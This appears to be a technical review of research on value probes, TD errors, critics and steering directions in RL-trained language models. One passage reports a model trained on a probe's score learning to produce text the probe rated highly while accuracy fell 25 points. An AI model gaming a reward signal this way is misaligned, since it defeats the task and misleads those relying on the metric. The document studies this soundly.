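The four probes should have the same architecture, read the same layers and tokens, and train on equal numbers of questions and answers. This is easy because the critic usually starts as a copy of the base model, so its activations have the same size. The critic should get two scores, one at the end of PPO and one after further training on answers from the frozen policy. If only the second score is good, the critic was lagging behind the policy. Wang and colleagues also froze the policy when they compared critic designs.

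The tester should score each predictor against Monte Carlo values from its own policy. To allow for differences in policy strength, the tester can report the share of the variance in measured changes that the predictor explains, after subtracting the variance due to sampling noise. A flat predictor then scores zero on any policy. The tester can also repeat the comparison on questions that each policy solves about half the time, although the stronger policy's questions will be harder.

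Even then, the policies write different answers, and one policy's text may be easier to judge. The tester should therefore repeat the test on shared text, using equal numbers of answers from all three policies. All the predictors read the same prefixes, and each policy continues every prefix to measure its own value. With 512 answers, nine anchors per answer and 128 continuations per policy from each anchor, this takes about 1.8 million continuations. Since most of the text each policy continues comes from the other two, increments need not average zero, so only the comparison with measured changes is valid. The probes also need new training labels, because the outcome of an answer that another policy finished is not a sample of the probed policy's success. One fresh continuation from each training prefix is enough.

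With shared text, the tester can also train a probe on the base model's activations to predict the GRPO policy's success, as a control. If this probe does as well as one trained on the GRPO policy's own activations, training changed how often the model succeeds but did not make its activations more predictive of success. Finally, the tester should repeat the whole design with several PPO and several GRPO training runs, because a difference between one run of each may be due to chance.

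### Estimates from one frozen policy

The closest existing comparison is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. On general maths, averaging the outcomes of answers with similar activations gave better estimates than the critic. This estimator measures how similar two partial answers are by matching each activation vector in the longer one to its nearest neighbour in the shorter one and summing the distances.

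An even simpler estimator also beat the critic. It averages the outcomes of answers to the same question that contain the same numbers up to that point. On number-heavy maths problems, its error was 0.136, compared with about 0.16 for both the critic and the group average, so the critic missed information about progress that was in the text. On science questions, where numbers rarely mark progress, the estimator was no better than the group average (0.217 against 0.215).

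Both estimators use the outcomes of up to 40 answers to the same question, whereas a probe must predict success on a new question from one partial answer. The policy in the critic comparison was Qwen2.5-1.5B before GRPO training, and the benchmark scores each prefix separately. These results are therefore evidence against standard critic training, but they do not show that a probe on a GRPO-trained model would have consistent TD errors.

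### POISE: a probe in place of the critic

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) uses a probe on the policy's activations during reinforcement learning. The method, POISE, replaces both PPO's critic and GRPO's group average. For Qwen3-4B, the probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's success rate on the question from 5,123 inputs. These are the layer 19 activations averaged over the last ten prompt tokens, the same activations averaged over the last ten reasoning tokens, and three averages of the model's next-token uncertainty.

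POISE samples two answers to each question and uses the probe's prediction for one answer as the baseline for the other. The swap is necessary because a baseline that depends on the answer being scored biases the policy's updates. If the probe predicted every outcome perfectly, for example, using its prediction as the same answer's baseline would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing. When Choi and colleagues removed the swap, the average score on seven maths benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

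They also compared the probe with a separately trained critic as large as the policy, using four models and five datasets. The probe had lower absolute error in 16 of the 20 model-dataset combinations and higher correlation with measured success rates in 18. For Qwen3-4B on one set of maths problems, the probe's error was 0.141 against the critic's 0.262, and its correlation was 0.87 against 0.68.

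This comparison favours the probe, though, because the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also received a finished answer. The answer seems to have mattered a great deal, since activations from the reasoning were the most useful single input and those from the prompt were much less useful. Both the critic and the probe were trained on the same 4,096 examples, which is very little for a network with billions of weights. The result shows that a policy's activations can be used to estimate question difficulty with little compute, but not that a probe beats a PPO critic given the same prefix.

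POISE also does not test how predictions change within an answer. The probe's target is the question's success rate, which is the same for every answer. A perfect probe would therefore output the same number throughout every answer to a question, making it the kind of constant predictor that the consistency tests are meant to detect. Choi and colleagues leave predictions at individual tokens to future work.

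With Qwen3-4B, the complete policy trained with POISE averaged 58.1%, and the one trained with PPO, whose critic predicted a value at every token, averaged 57.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the averages were 49.9% and 49.3%. These scores are weak evidence of how accurate the values were, since PPO can improve a policy even with a flat critic. The probe's accuracy, which is more relevant here, stayed stable as the policy improved when checked every 40 steps against eight fresh answers per question. But POISE updates the probe at every step, so this doesn't show that a probe trained once would still work after further training of the policy.

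### Overlap between value neurons

Xu and colleagues trained value probes on a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models tuned from it, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo and Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero. They then kept the activation coordinates to which each probe gave the most weight, which they call value neurons. The table gives the overlap between these sets, averaged over layers 2 to 4. Overlap is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

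| Neurons removed | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 | 0.333 |
| 90% | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 | 0.053 |
| 99% | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 | 0.005 |

Each layer of this model has 3,584 coordinates, so removing 99% leaves about 36. An overlap of 0.283 means that two sets share about 16 of their 36 coordinates, while two random sets would share less than one on average. The two tuned models' sets share about 14. If each had independently kept a random 16 of the base model's 36, they would share only about seven, so some coordinates seem especially likely to be kept for all three probes.

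The overlap with the base model suggests that some information about success is stored in similar places before and after reinforcement learning. But the table cannot be used to compare PPO with GRPO, because Xu and colleagues do not specify the algorithms. They say that both tuned models were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using different pipelines. The name PPO-Zero suggests that one of them was trained with PPO. Even if the other was trained with GRPO, the two models' overlaps with the base model are too similar to suggest that a critic shifted the location of this information further.

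The comparison also lacks an important baseline, the overlap between two probes trained on the same model with different sampled answers. If that overlap were also about 0.3, this method would have detected no effect of tuning, whereas an overlap of 0.9 would imply that tuning had changed which neurons are selected in most cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how stable the selected neurons are across different answers. They also mention that value neurons may coincide with coordinates that have unusually large activations, which a probe could select whatever its target. However, in SimpleRL-Zoo, neurons selected by a probe for next-token prediction overlapped with value neurons by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance, which counts against this explanation.

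To find out whether the tuned models' values are TD-consistent, the tester has to compare the probes' outputs along an answer with measured values. Overlap in neuron positions is not evidence of consistency, because two probes can read the same 36 neurons and combine them differently, so that one gives nearly flat predictions while the other follows every jump. Two models could also store equally accurate values in entirely different neurons.

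### What training without a critic might add

A small study suggests that critic-free training can make correctness easier for a probe to detect at the end of the reasoning. In the Stanford course report *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with RLOO on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. After 100 updates, the probe's AUROC at the end of the reasoning had risen from 0.912 to 0.982. At random tokens within the reasoning, it was 0.562 before and after training.

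The probe predicted whether the next answer the model wrote would be correct. By the end of the reasoning, the model has often worked out an equation, so the probe may only be detecting whether that equation is right. The low score in the middle of the reasoning is hard to interpret without Monte Carlo values, because the outcome may still have been undecided at those tokens.

Some of the model's responses contained several attempts at an answer, and a probe made a prediction at the start of each one. In 490 responses that began with a correct attempt and ended with a wrong one, the average prediction fell from 0.856 to 0.154. In 150 that went from wrong to correct, it rose from 0.156 to 0.580. These changes are large and in the right direction, but each prediction concerns the attempt the model was about to write rather than its final answer. A value function would already have been low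 at the first attempt if the model was likely to abandon it for a wrong one.

Theory gives some reason to expect critic-free training to teach a model about value within an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that GRPO assigns credit more finely than one number per answer whenever several answers in a group begin with the same tokens. Suppose a group has four answers, two beginning with A and two with B, and only one of the A answers is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58. The tokens that form A receive both advantages, which average +0.58. They would get the same advantage if their reward were 0.5, the success rate of the two answers that begin with A, because (0.5 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 0.58.

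In general, when several answers share an opening, their combined update on it is the same as if GRPO had used a Monte Carlo value for that opening. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings are common in real training, but after two answers diverge, each token gets only its own answer's outcome. The result is also about the policy's training signal, which need not leave a readable estimate in the policy's activations.

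Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that critic-free updates carry another kind of value information. To compute weight changes, training passes a signal backwards through the model's activations. If tokens were continuous, this signal would on average equal the gradient of the value, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase expected reward. Real tokens are discrete, so the equality is only approximate, and the proposed error bound is smaller when the model is more certain of its next token. The signal exists only during training, so a probe cannot read it while the model is writing an answer. It is also a direction rather than an estimate of the chance of success.

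### The value implied by token probabilities

A critic-free model may also contain value information in its output probabilities. The argument concerns a policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio between the policy's token probabilities and the reference's. At each prefix s, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximize

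Σₐ π(a | s) · [ U(s + a) − β · ln( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ]

Here U(s + a) is the highest expected reward, minus later penalties, that any policy can obtain from the prefix s + a. For a finished answer, U is the outcome. This quantity is called the soft value. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( U(s + a)/β ) / Z(s)

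where Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a | s) · exp( U(s + a)/β ) over all tokens. If we put this solution back into the first expression, the maximum comes to β · ln Z(s), which is by definition U(s). Taking logarithms of the solution then gives

β · ln( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = U(s + a) − U(s)

So the change in soft value at a token equals β times the log ratio of the token's tuned probability to its reference probability. One could compute this change from those two probabilities, without a critic or a probe.

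In the earlier example, the reference model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It then succeeds 70% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. Suppose training can change only this first step, and β = 0.5. The best policy writes A with probability 0.803, and the soft value at the start is 0.554. The scaled log ratio for A is 0.5 · ln(0.803/0.6) = 0.146, which equals 0.7 − 0.554.

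The soft value is not the policy's chance of success. The tuned policy succeeds with probability 0.803 × 0.7 + 0.197 × 0.2 = 0.602, and the soft value is lower by the penalty of 0.047. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, therefore derive a version for the ordinary value V:

β · ln( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − β · KL(s) = V(s + a) − V(s)

Here KL(s) is the KL divergence at that prefix. For A, the left side is 0.146 − 0.047 and the true increment is 0.7 − 0.602, both about 0.098. The derivation assumes that the choice of each token ignores penalties on later tokens, which makes no difference in this example because only one step can change.

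### Why a GRPO model need not satisfy the relation

The implied increments on the left side of the last equation automatically average zero at every prefix, as the Bellman test requires, because KL(s), the average log ratio under the policy, is subtracted from each log ratio. This would be true of any two models with the same vocabulary, even if neither had been trained with rewards. The test can fail only at the outcome, where the increments may not add up to the outcome minus the starting value. If they do add up for every possible answer, the implied value equals the policy's true value, by the uniqueness argument given earlier.

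Kang and colleagues train the policy to meet this condition. For each answer, they subtract the group's average reward from the answer's reward, and their loss is half the squared difference between that result and the sum of the answer's implied increments. They report better results than GRPO on four maths benchmarks. Because their method adds the condition as a training target, this is not evidence that GRPO alone produces it.

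There are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary GRPO model satisfies this relation. The relation holds at the optimum of the penalized objective, and actual training stops far short of that. Kang and colleagues used β = 0.0005 in their main runs. At the optimum with that β, a token that lowers the value by 0.1 would have its probability divided by about e²⁰⁰, so the policy would practically never write it. Real models still make such errors after reinforcement learning. Many training runs, including those by Choi and colleagues, also use no KL penalty (β = 0), so the relation doesn't apply to them.

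GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doubles the reward scale on a question with a 50% success rate and more than triples it at 90%. A single β would therefore not fit all questions, even at the optimum. Training can also change a model's wording or formatting, which alters token probabilities without affecting the chance of success, so a large log ratio may reflect a change in phrasing.

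A tester can check how well the relation holds for a particular GRPO model. For each of several answers to a question, the tester sums the log ratios minus their KL terms. The tester then regresses the outcome minus the question's success rate on this sum, across all questions, and the fitted slope replaces β. If the sum predicts outcomes on new questions, the tester can compare the implied increments with Monte Carlo changes.

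The available evidence on log ratios as a guide to progress is weak and mixed. Xu and colleagues had models propose four candidate next steps and used the log ratio between the tuned and base models to choose one. Averaged over three models, accuracy on a set of competition-style maths problems was 63.5% with the log ratio, 66.1% with random choice and 72.3% with a probe trained on measured TD errors. On grade-school problems with one model, accuracy was 92.8% with the log ratio and 90.7% with random choice. They used the ratio without the KL correction, and one of the three models was a general instruction-tuned Llama, so the results do not directly test the relation in GRPO-trained models.

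## Whether models compute and use the signals that probes read

A probe could pass every consistency test and still read information that the model never uses. Papers on the subject often slide between three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Success can be decoded | The probe predicts outcomes on new questions better than baselines that see only the question or the text |
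| The model computes a value or a TD error | A signal in the activations follows the measured value throughout an answer, including stretches where nothing changes, and later activations depend on it |
| The model's behaviour depends on the signal | Changing only that signal changes what the model does, in the way a real change in value would |

A probe can predict success even when the model has not computed it. After the wrong factorization of 1092, the activations contain the wrong factors because they are in the text. A probe trained on thousands of graded answers can learn that such factors lead to failure. In that case, the probe computes the value rather than the model. A signal could also control how confident a model sounds and how often it checks its work without tracking its chance of success.

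*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) reports that a linear probe can tell which of several plausible next tokens has better long-run prospects, and that choosing tokens by the probe's output can improve the chance of success. Software outside the model reads the probe and makes the choice, so this improvement doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

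Xu and colleagues make a strong version of the second claim, that models contain a sparse "reward subsystem" of value neurons and dopamine neurons.

The value probe's AUROC hardly changed when they removed all but the most heavily weighted 1% of its inputs, so a few dozen numbers are enough for this prediction. However, they scored the probe only before the first token of the answer and at its last token, so the scores don't show whether it follows the value in between. At the last token, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8 in four models, whereas exact values would score 1. Before the first token, the average AUROC was 0.67. That average uses the best-performing number of coordinates in each case, so it is slightly too high if they picked that number on the same questions.

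The dopamine probe comes closer to a real test because it is trained to predict measured changes in value. Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs, estimated the value at every paragraph boundary from sampled continuations, and trained a small network to predict the change over a paragraph from the paragraph's average activations. They kept only paragraphs in which the measured value changed by more than 0.3, in both training and evaluation.

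For the 7-billion-parameter model SimpleRL-Zoo on the MATH-500 benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.281 with a threshold of 0.3, averaged over all layers and three training runs. It was 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 with 0.2, and 0.193 with 0.4. Xu and colleagues cite these figures to support the 0.3 threshold.

A rank correlation of 0.281 corresponds to getting the direction of a change right about 69% of the time, assuming that rises and falls are equally common and that the probe's output carries no information about the size of a change. Under the same assumptions, a probe that always got the direction right would have a rank correlation of 0.75. The 69% is well above the 50% to 54% that PPO critics achieved, but those critics were also tested on small changes. Because 0.281 is an average over layers that includes poor ones, the best layer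 must do better.

A TD error should stay near zero at most steps. Because small changes were left out, the dopamine probe never learned to do this, and its score doesn't test whether it does. The probe could output +0.5 or −0.5 in every paragraph where the value barely changes and keep the same correlation. Its outputs over an answer would then not add up to the outcome minus the starting value, as real increments do. A tester could check this by running the trained probe on all paragraphs and reporting its outputs where the measured value stayed level.

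The filter can also let noise through if the tester samples only a few continuations. If the true value stays at 0.5 and the tester samples 16 continuations at each boundary, about 11% of the measured changes will exceed 0.3 by chance.

Xu and colleagues also normalized each activation by its mean and standard deviation over the whole answer, which leaks information from later tokens into earlier paragraphs.

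The probe seems to carry some information about ordinary paragraphs. In the guided search described earlier, it scored every candidate step, whatever the size of the change, and choosing steps by score worked better than choosing at random. A probe trained on MATH-500 also worked on grade-school problems, where Llama-3.1-8B reached 94.4% with the probe and 90.7% with random choice. These results are good evidence that activations contain information about progress.

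Xu and colleagues' plots of a single neuron, coordinate 1517 of layer 5, add little to this. The neuron dips at an error, as described at the start, and peaks where the model finds a key step. The same coordinate was among the 50 most heavily weighted in its layer on a second dataset, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But the plots include no matched positions for comparison, so they cannot show how often the neuron peaks or dips when nothing important happens.

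### Whether a model needs a TD error

A probe trained on measured changes can predict them fairly well by detecting paragraphs that usually help or hurt, without comparing a new value with an old one.

The Bellman relation suggests a way to distinguish a TD error from a detector of good steps. Suppose a problem needs one key step, and the model succeeds 90% of the time after writing it and 10% of the time otherwise. The model writes the step with probability 0.95 from one prefix, so the value there is already 0.86 and the step raises it by only 0.04. It writes the step with probability 0.2 from another prefix, so the value there is 0.26 and the step raises it by 0.64. A detector of good steps would respond about equally in both cases, while a TD error should be 16 times as large in the second. Xu and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

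A model also may not need a TD error while it writes an answer. In reinforcement learning, the TD error corrects an earlier estimate so that the next attempt goes better. A language model with fixed weights can make a new value estimate from the whole prefix at every token, so it has no obvious use for the difference between two estimates.

A TD error is useful when a model learns from rewards in its prompt, and Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for one in that setting in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3 70B play a simple two-choice game for 30 rounds, with the rewards of past rounds in its prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as features of which only a few are active at once, and fitted Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the model's choices.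 One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's TD errors.

When Demircan and colleagues switched this feature off, the model played worse and less like a Q-learner. Its play did not become less like a Q-learner's when they switched off the feature least correlated with the TD error. Setting the first feature to a large negative number made later activations less correlated with both action values and TD errors. The second claim needs this sort of evidence because TD learning uses the TD error to update later values. But the result concerns rewards written in a prompt, so it does not show that a model tracks the success of its own answer.

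### What removing value neurons shows

Xu and colleagues also tested the third claim by ablation, which here means setting chosen activations to zero while the model works. In one layer of SimpleRL-Zoo at a time, they removed the 1% of coordinates with the most weight in the value probe and measured accuracy on MATH-500, which was 75.2% before any change:

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Strongest control |
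|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

In layer 2, the strongest control was removing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activations. Xu and colleagues tried this only in layer 2. In the other layers, the strongest control used coordinates chosen by Wanda, a pruning score that combines the sizes of weights and activations.

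The value neurons clearly matter for solving these problems, but damage to reasoning does not show that they represent value. The model might need the same coordinates for arithmetic, keeping track of symbols or writing in a readable format. The damage even seems too great for a value signal. If a model used its value estimate to decide when to check its work or try another approach, losing the estimate should make it fail only the problems it solves because of those decisions. A model that never reconsidered would presumably still solve far more than 1.2% of the problems.

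Xu and colleagues cite factual recall as evidence that the effect is specific to reward. After they removed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. On grade-school maths it fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. These results make a general breakdown unlikely, but factual answers are short, and a small disturbance accumulates over a long calculation. If the ablation added a fatal error to just 1.4% of steps, a one-step answer would barely be affected, but a 50-step answer would avoid such errors only about half the time, enough to lower accuracy from 75.2% to 37%. A better control would be a task that is equally long but involves little uncertainty about success, such as copying and sorting a long list.

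Xu and colleagues also removed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers. This moved the peaks and dips in neuron 1517's curve, while removing random neurons left the curve mostly unchanged. They take this as a sign that value neurons feed into dopamine neurons. But an ablation that damages the model this badly could alter many later neurons, so the experiment should also check whether later neurons unrelated to reward change.

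Xu and colleagues describe the intervention results as preliminary. They thank Nell Watson for an independent pre-registered replication (one whose plan was recorded in advance) and write that it improved their understanding of the results. They do not say whether the replication reproduced the results, and there seems to be no public report of it.

### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used a different method, which does not train on the outcomes of answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, receives +1 or −1 after each attempt, and eventually discovers the criterion. For each conversation, they took the first paragraph after the discovery and subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activation on the tokens before the criterion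 was met from its average activation on the tokens after. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all conversations.

In layers 21 and 22, Jiang and colleagues' axis separated tokens before and after the criterion was met with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 new criteria. Token position could explain much of this, because the tokens after that point always come later in the paragraph. Position alone gives an AUROC of 0.83 if the criterion is equally likely to be met anywhere in the paragraph. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may contain features peculiar to how they built it, so its behaviour on other tasks is more informative.

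One such task was a set of 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. After each answer, Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether the answer was correct. Activations just before its reply lay further along the axis when it usually said yes, with an AUROC above 0.75. This links the axis to stated confidence, which can differ from the actual chance of success.

They also found that the activations' projection onto the axis drops just before the model backtracks. They identified backtracking by phrases such as "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm", which are unreliable markers of self-correction. Answers containing such a phrase had lower projections on average than other answers of similar length.

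A drop along the axis just before "Wait" could reflect a fall in value or, more simply, a change that makes the word more likely. The activations before a token determine that token's probability, so a direction that makes "Wait" less likely would drop when the model is about to write it. Measuring value from sampled continuations at several earlier positions would help tell these explanations apart. If the axis tracks value, it should fall where the measured value falls, which may be hundreds of tokens before "Wait".

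The results on code are harder to reconcile with a value function. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with corrupted versions. Shuffling the lines lowered the projection most (a standardized difference of 1.05), followed by replacing variable names with single letters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects. A bug can make a program fail, but renaming variables consistently does not, so an exact value function would fall only at the bug. The axis seems to respond partly to how orderly the code looks.

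The projection can also rise for reasons unrelated to the task. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to choose a particular word from a list. The preferred word had the highest projection among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. When asked to use the preferred word in variable names, such models wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Naming a variable "keyboard" does not make a program more likely to be correct. The training may have made the word itself a goal, so that using it did raise expected reward. In that case, the axis mixes several goals and does not estimate success on the problem at hand.

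The axis cannot pass or fail a Bellman test in its current form. Jiang and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the activations and the axis, averaged over the tokens of a passage. This number lies between −1 and 1, and a value of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular chance of success. Even a score that contains all the information in the true value, such as the exact log-odds of success, need not have an average change of zero.

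Researchers can test the projection like any other probe, by reading it at single positions and calibrating it against outcomes. If the resulting probabilities fail the tests only because a single number is too crude a summary, adding other activations as inputs should make them pass.

### Changing behaviour along the axis

The strongest evidence in the study comes from steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's activations while it processes and generates text. When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards high value, it more often answered "yes" when asked whether a partial answer would turn out correct, and it backtracked less. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When they asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, the effect on "yes" reversed, so the direction does not simply make the model answer "yes".

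These results support the claim that confidence and self-correction depend on something along this direction. They are weaker evidence that the direction represents value, because a direction for boldness or terse writing could produce much the same behaviour. Steering towards high value also made the model write less code and fewer comments, which is consistent with either greater confidence or a simple change of style.

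*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a similar direction found by a different method. Two vectors were extracted from models trained in a maze of neutral symbols, one for rewarded paths and one for punished paths. Steering with the punishment vector caused backtracking and uncertainty on unrelated tasks, but also refusals and negative statements about the model itself. The effects appeared even in models that had never trained in the maze, so the direction did not come from that training. Because two such different methods both found directions that affect self-correction, it is less likely that either result is an accident of its dataset. However, the wide range of effects suggests that the direction represents a general contrast between things going well and badly, and the chance of a correct answer may be only one part of that contrast.

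### A signal that detects errors but does not fix them

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained logistic regressions on a model's activations to predict whether its answer to a maths problem was wrong, and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.953 at the end of the answer on 200 new problems. On a smaller set of 89, it was 0.787 after the first step (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840) and 0.800 at the end. A classifier given only the first step's text reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model already predicts at the first step whether its reasoning will succeed. But AUROC here compares answers to different problems, so the probe may only be detecting that some problems are hard. The first step's text is a weak baseline for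 difficulty, and the problem's wording would be a better one.

Among answers to the same problem, wrong ones had clearly higher error scores than correct ones for three of four models, with standardized differences of 0.55 to 0.69, and slightly higher scores for the fourth (0.13). Each model had only 13 to 24 problems with both outcomes. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, correct answers had the higher scores, but the difference was not significant. The comparison supports a signal about the particular attempt in some models, but provides little evidence about the first step.

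Yuan and colleagues also describe two patterns over time. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the answer. The Bellman relation has something to say about these patterns, because for exact values the gap at any position is

E[ V | success ] − E[ V | failure ] = Var(V) / ( p · (1 − p) )

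Here p is the overall success rate, and Var(V) is the variance of the values at that position over all answers. Increments are uncorrelated with earlier values, so neither the variance nor the gap can shrink from one step to the next. In the example with steps A and B, the gap is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24 after the first step and 1 at the end.

The pattern in the 3B model therefore cannot come from exact values, provided finished answers stay in the averages. It could come from a probe that reads the problem's difficulty early and gradually loses that information, as Bulut's probe seemed to do. The 7B model's pattern has the shape that exact values would produce, but its gap late in the answer is only 0.38, far from 1. Both comparisons are rough, because Yuan and colleagues trained their main probe on the last token of complete answers, and its scores at earlier steps may be on a different scale.

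### What the four interventions tested

The verdict of "not causal" rests on four experiments, all of which measured accuracy:

| Experiment | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the error direction during writing | From 53% to between 47% and 56% | From 60% to between 60% and 64% |
| Choosing the answer with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random choice 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random choice 72%, majority vote 75%) |
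| Retrying and keeping the attempt the probe prefers | 60%, unchanged | 70%, unchanged |
| Blending in half of the activations from a correct answer | From 65% to 0% | From 33% to 7% |

Only the first experiment tests whether the model uses the signal. Choosing among answers and retrying test how useful the probe is to someone else, and the probe did poorly at both. Blending replaces far more than the signal because it mixes activations from different texts. Yuan and colleagues report that the output became incoherent, and incoherent output can't show what role one direction in the activations plays.

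One result also conflicts with the verdict: subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on the problems used for the blending test. This is probably not a real gain either. All the 7B figures in that test are consistent with a sample of 15 attempts, which would make the gain two extra correct answers. But a sample that small cannot support a claim of no effect.

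Other studies have found similarly weak effects on accuracy. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with explicit backtracking. They could decode whether the model's reasoning was on the right track, but none of the directions they found consistently improved the reasoning when they steered along it. Because the model is so small, they could search for such directions much more thoroughly than is possible in a large model.

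*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) removed the part of the activations that carried correctness information shared by different models. This changed 1.5% of predictions, but only 5 of the 800 problems were suitable for the test. With a looser criterion and 224 problems, the removal changed 5.5% of predictions, which suggests a small effect.

Yeung and Ramaswamy compared steering along their probe's direction with steering along random directions. Depending on the steering strength, the probe's direction did between 7 points worse and 2 points better than the random ones. With 97 prefixes, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

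They then trained the model with the probe's output as the reward. Accuracy fell by 25 points because the model learned to produce text that the probe scored highly. After this training, steering along the probe's direction appeared to raise accuracy by 8 points. They interpret this as a sign that training made a previously unused direction affect the model's behaviour. If the second test was as small as the first, 8 points is little more than one standard error. The possibility still matters to anyone who trains on a probe's output, because that training may change how the model uses the signal.

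### Whether the results conflict

Jiang and colleagues found that their direction affects behaviour, and Yuan and colleagues found that theirs does not fix errors. Both can be right, because they measured different outcomes. Steering a model towards low value may make it reconsider more often, but reconsidering helps only if the model can find its errors without spoiling too many right answers. If 60% of its answers are right before it reconsiders, the share of wrong answers it repairs must be more than 1.5 times the share of right answers it spoils for accuracy to rise. When Yuan and colleagues made their models retry every answer, accuracy fell by 3 points.

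The two studies may also have found different signals. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the axis rises and falls with stated confidence, whereas Yuan and colleagues' probe often disagrees with stated confidence when the model is wrong. Their model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for correct ones, and 65% of the wrong answers had both a high confidence rating and a high error score from the probe. One direction may therefore control how confidently the model acts, while another contains more information about whether it is right. The studies also used different models, so the simplest test would be to compute both directions in the same model and measure the angle between them.

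The signal also appears in different layers in different studies. Xu and colleagues removed neurons in layers 2 to 5. In Qwen3-8B, the value axis takes its final form only after layer 13. Yuan and colleagues place the error signal in the upper third of the network, although for several of their models the best layer was about halfway up or lower. Probes may be able to predict success from many layers because different layers contain different correlates of it, such as question length in the early layers and the state of the argument in later ones. A single value estimate that the model computes once and then uses would probably be easier to locate.

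### A direct test of use

Steering experiments usually choose a strength by trial and error, but measured values let the tester use a difference that occurs naturally. The tester collects prefixes from the same questions with measured values near 0.8 and near 0.3, and records the average difference in the signal between the two groups. The tester then shifts the signal in the 0.8 prefixes by that difference, toward the 0.3 group, samples continuations, and counts how often the model reconsiders within the next 200 tokens.

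In an invented example, the model reconsiders in 10% of continuations from the 0.8 prefixes and 40% from the 0.3 prefixes. Shifting the signal raises the rate at the 0.8 prefixes to 25%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction raises it to 12%. The signal's specific effect is 13 points, or 43% of the natural 30-point difference between the prefixes. A result like this would mean that the model's behaviour depends on the signal enough to matter in ordinary use, which an effect at an extreme steering strength would not show.

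If most of these continuations become incoherent or end without an answer, the shift has disturbed more than one signal, and the tester should discard the result.

The tester can also do the reverse and raise the signal in the 0.3 prefixes to its level at 0.8. If the model depends on the signal, it should reconsider less often, even though its reasoning still contains the fault that lowered the value. If the rate stays at 40%, something else in the activations triggers the reconsideration.
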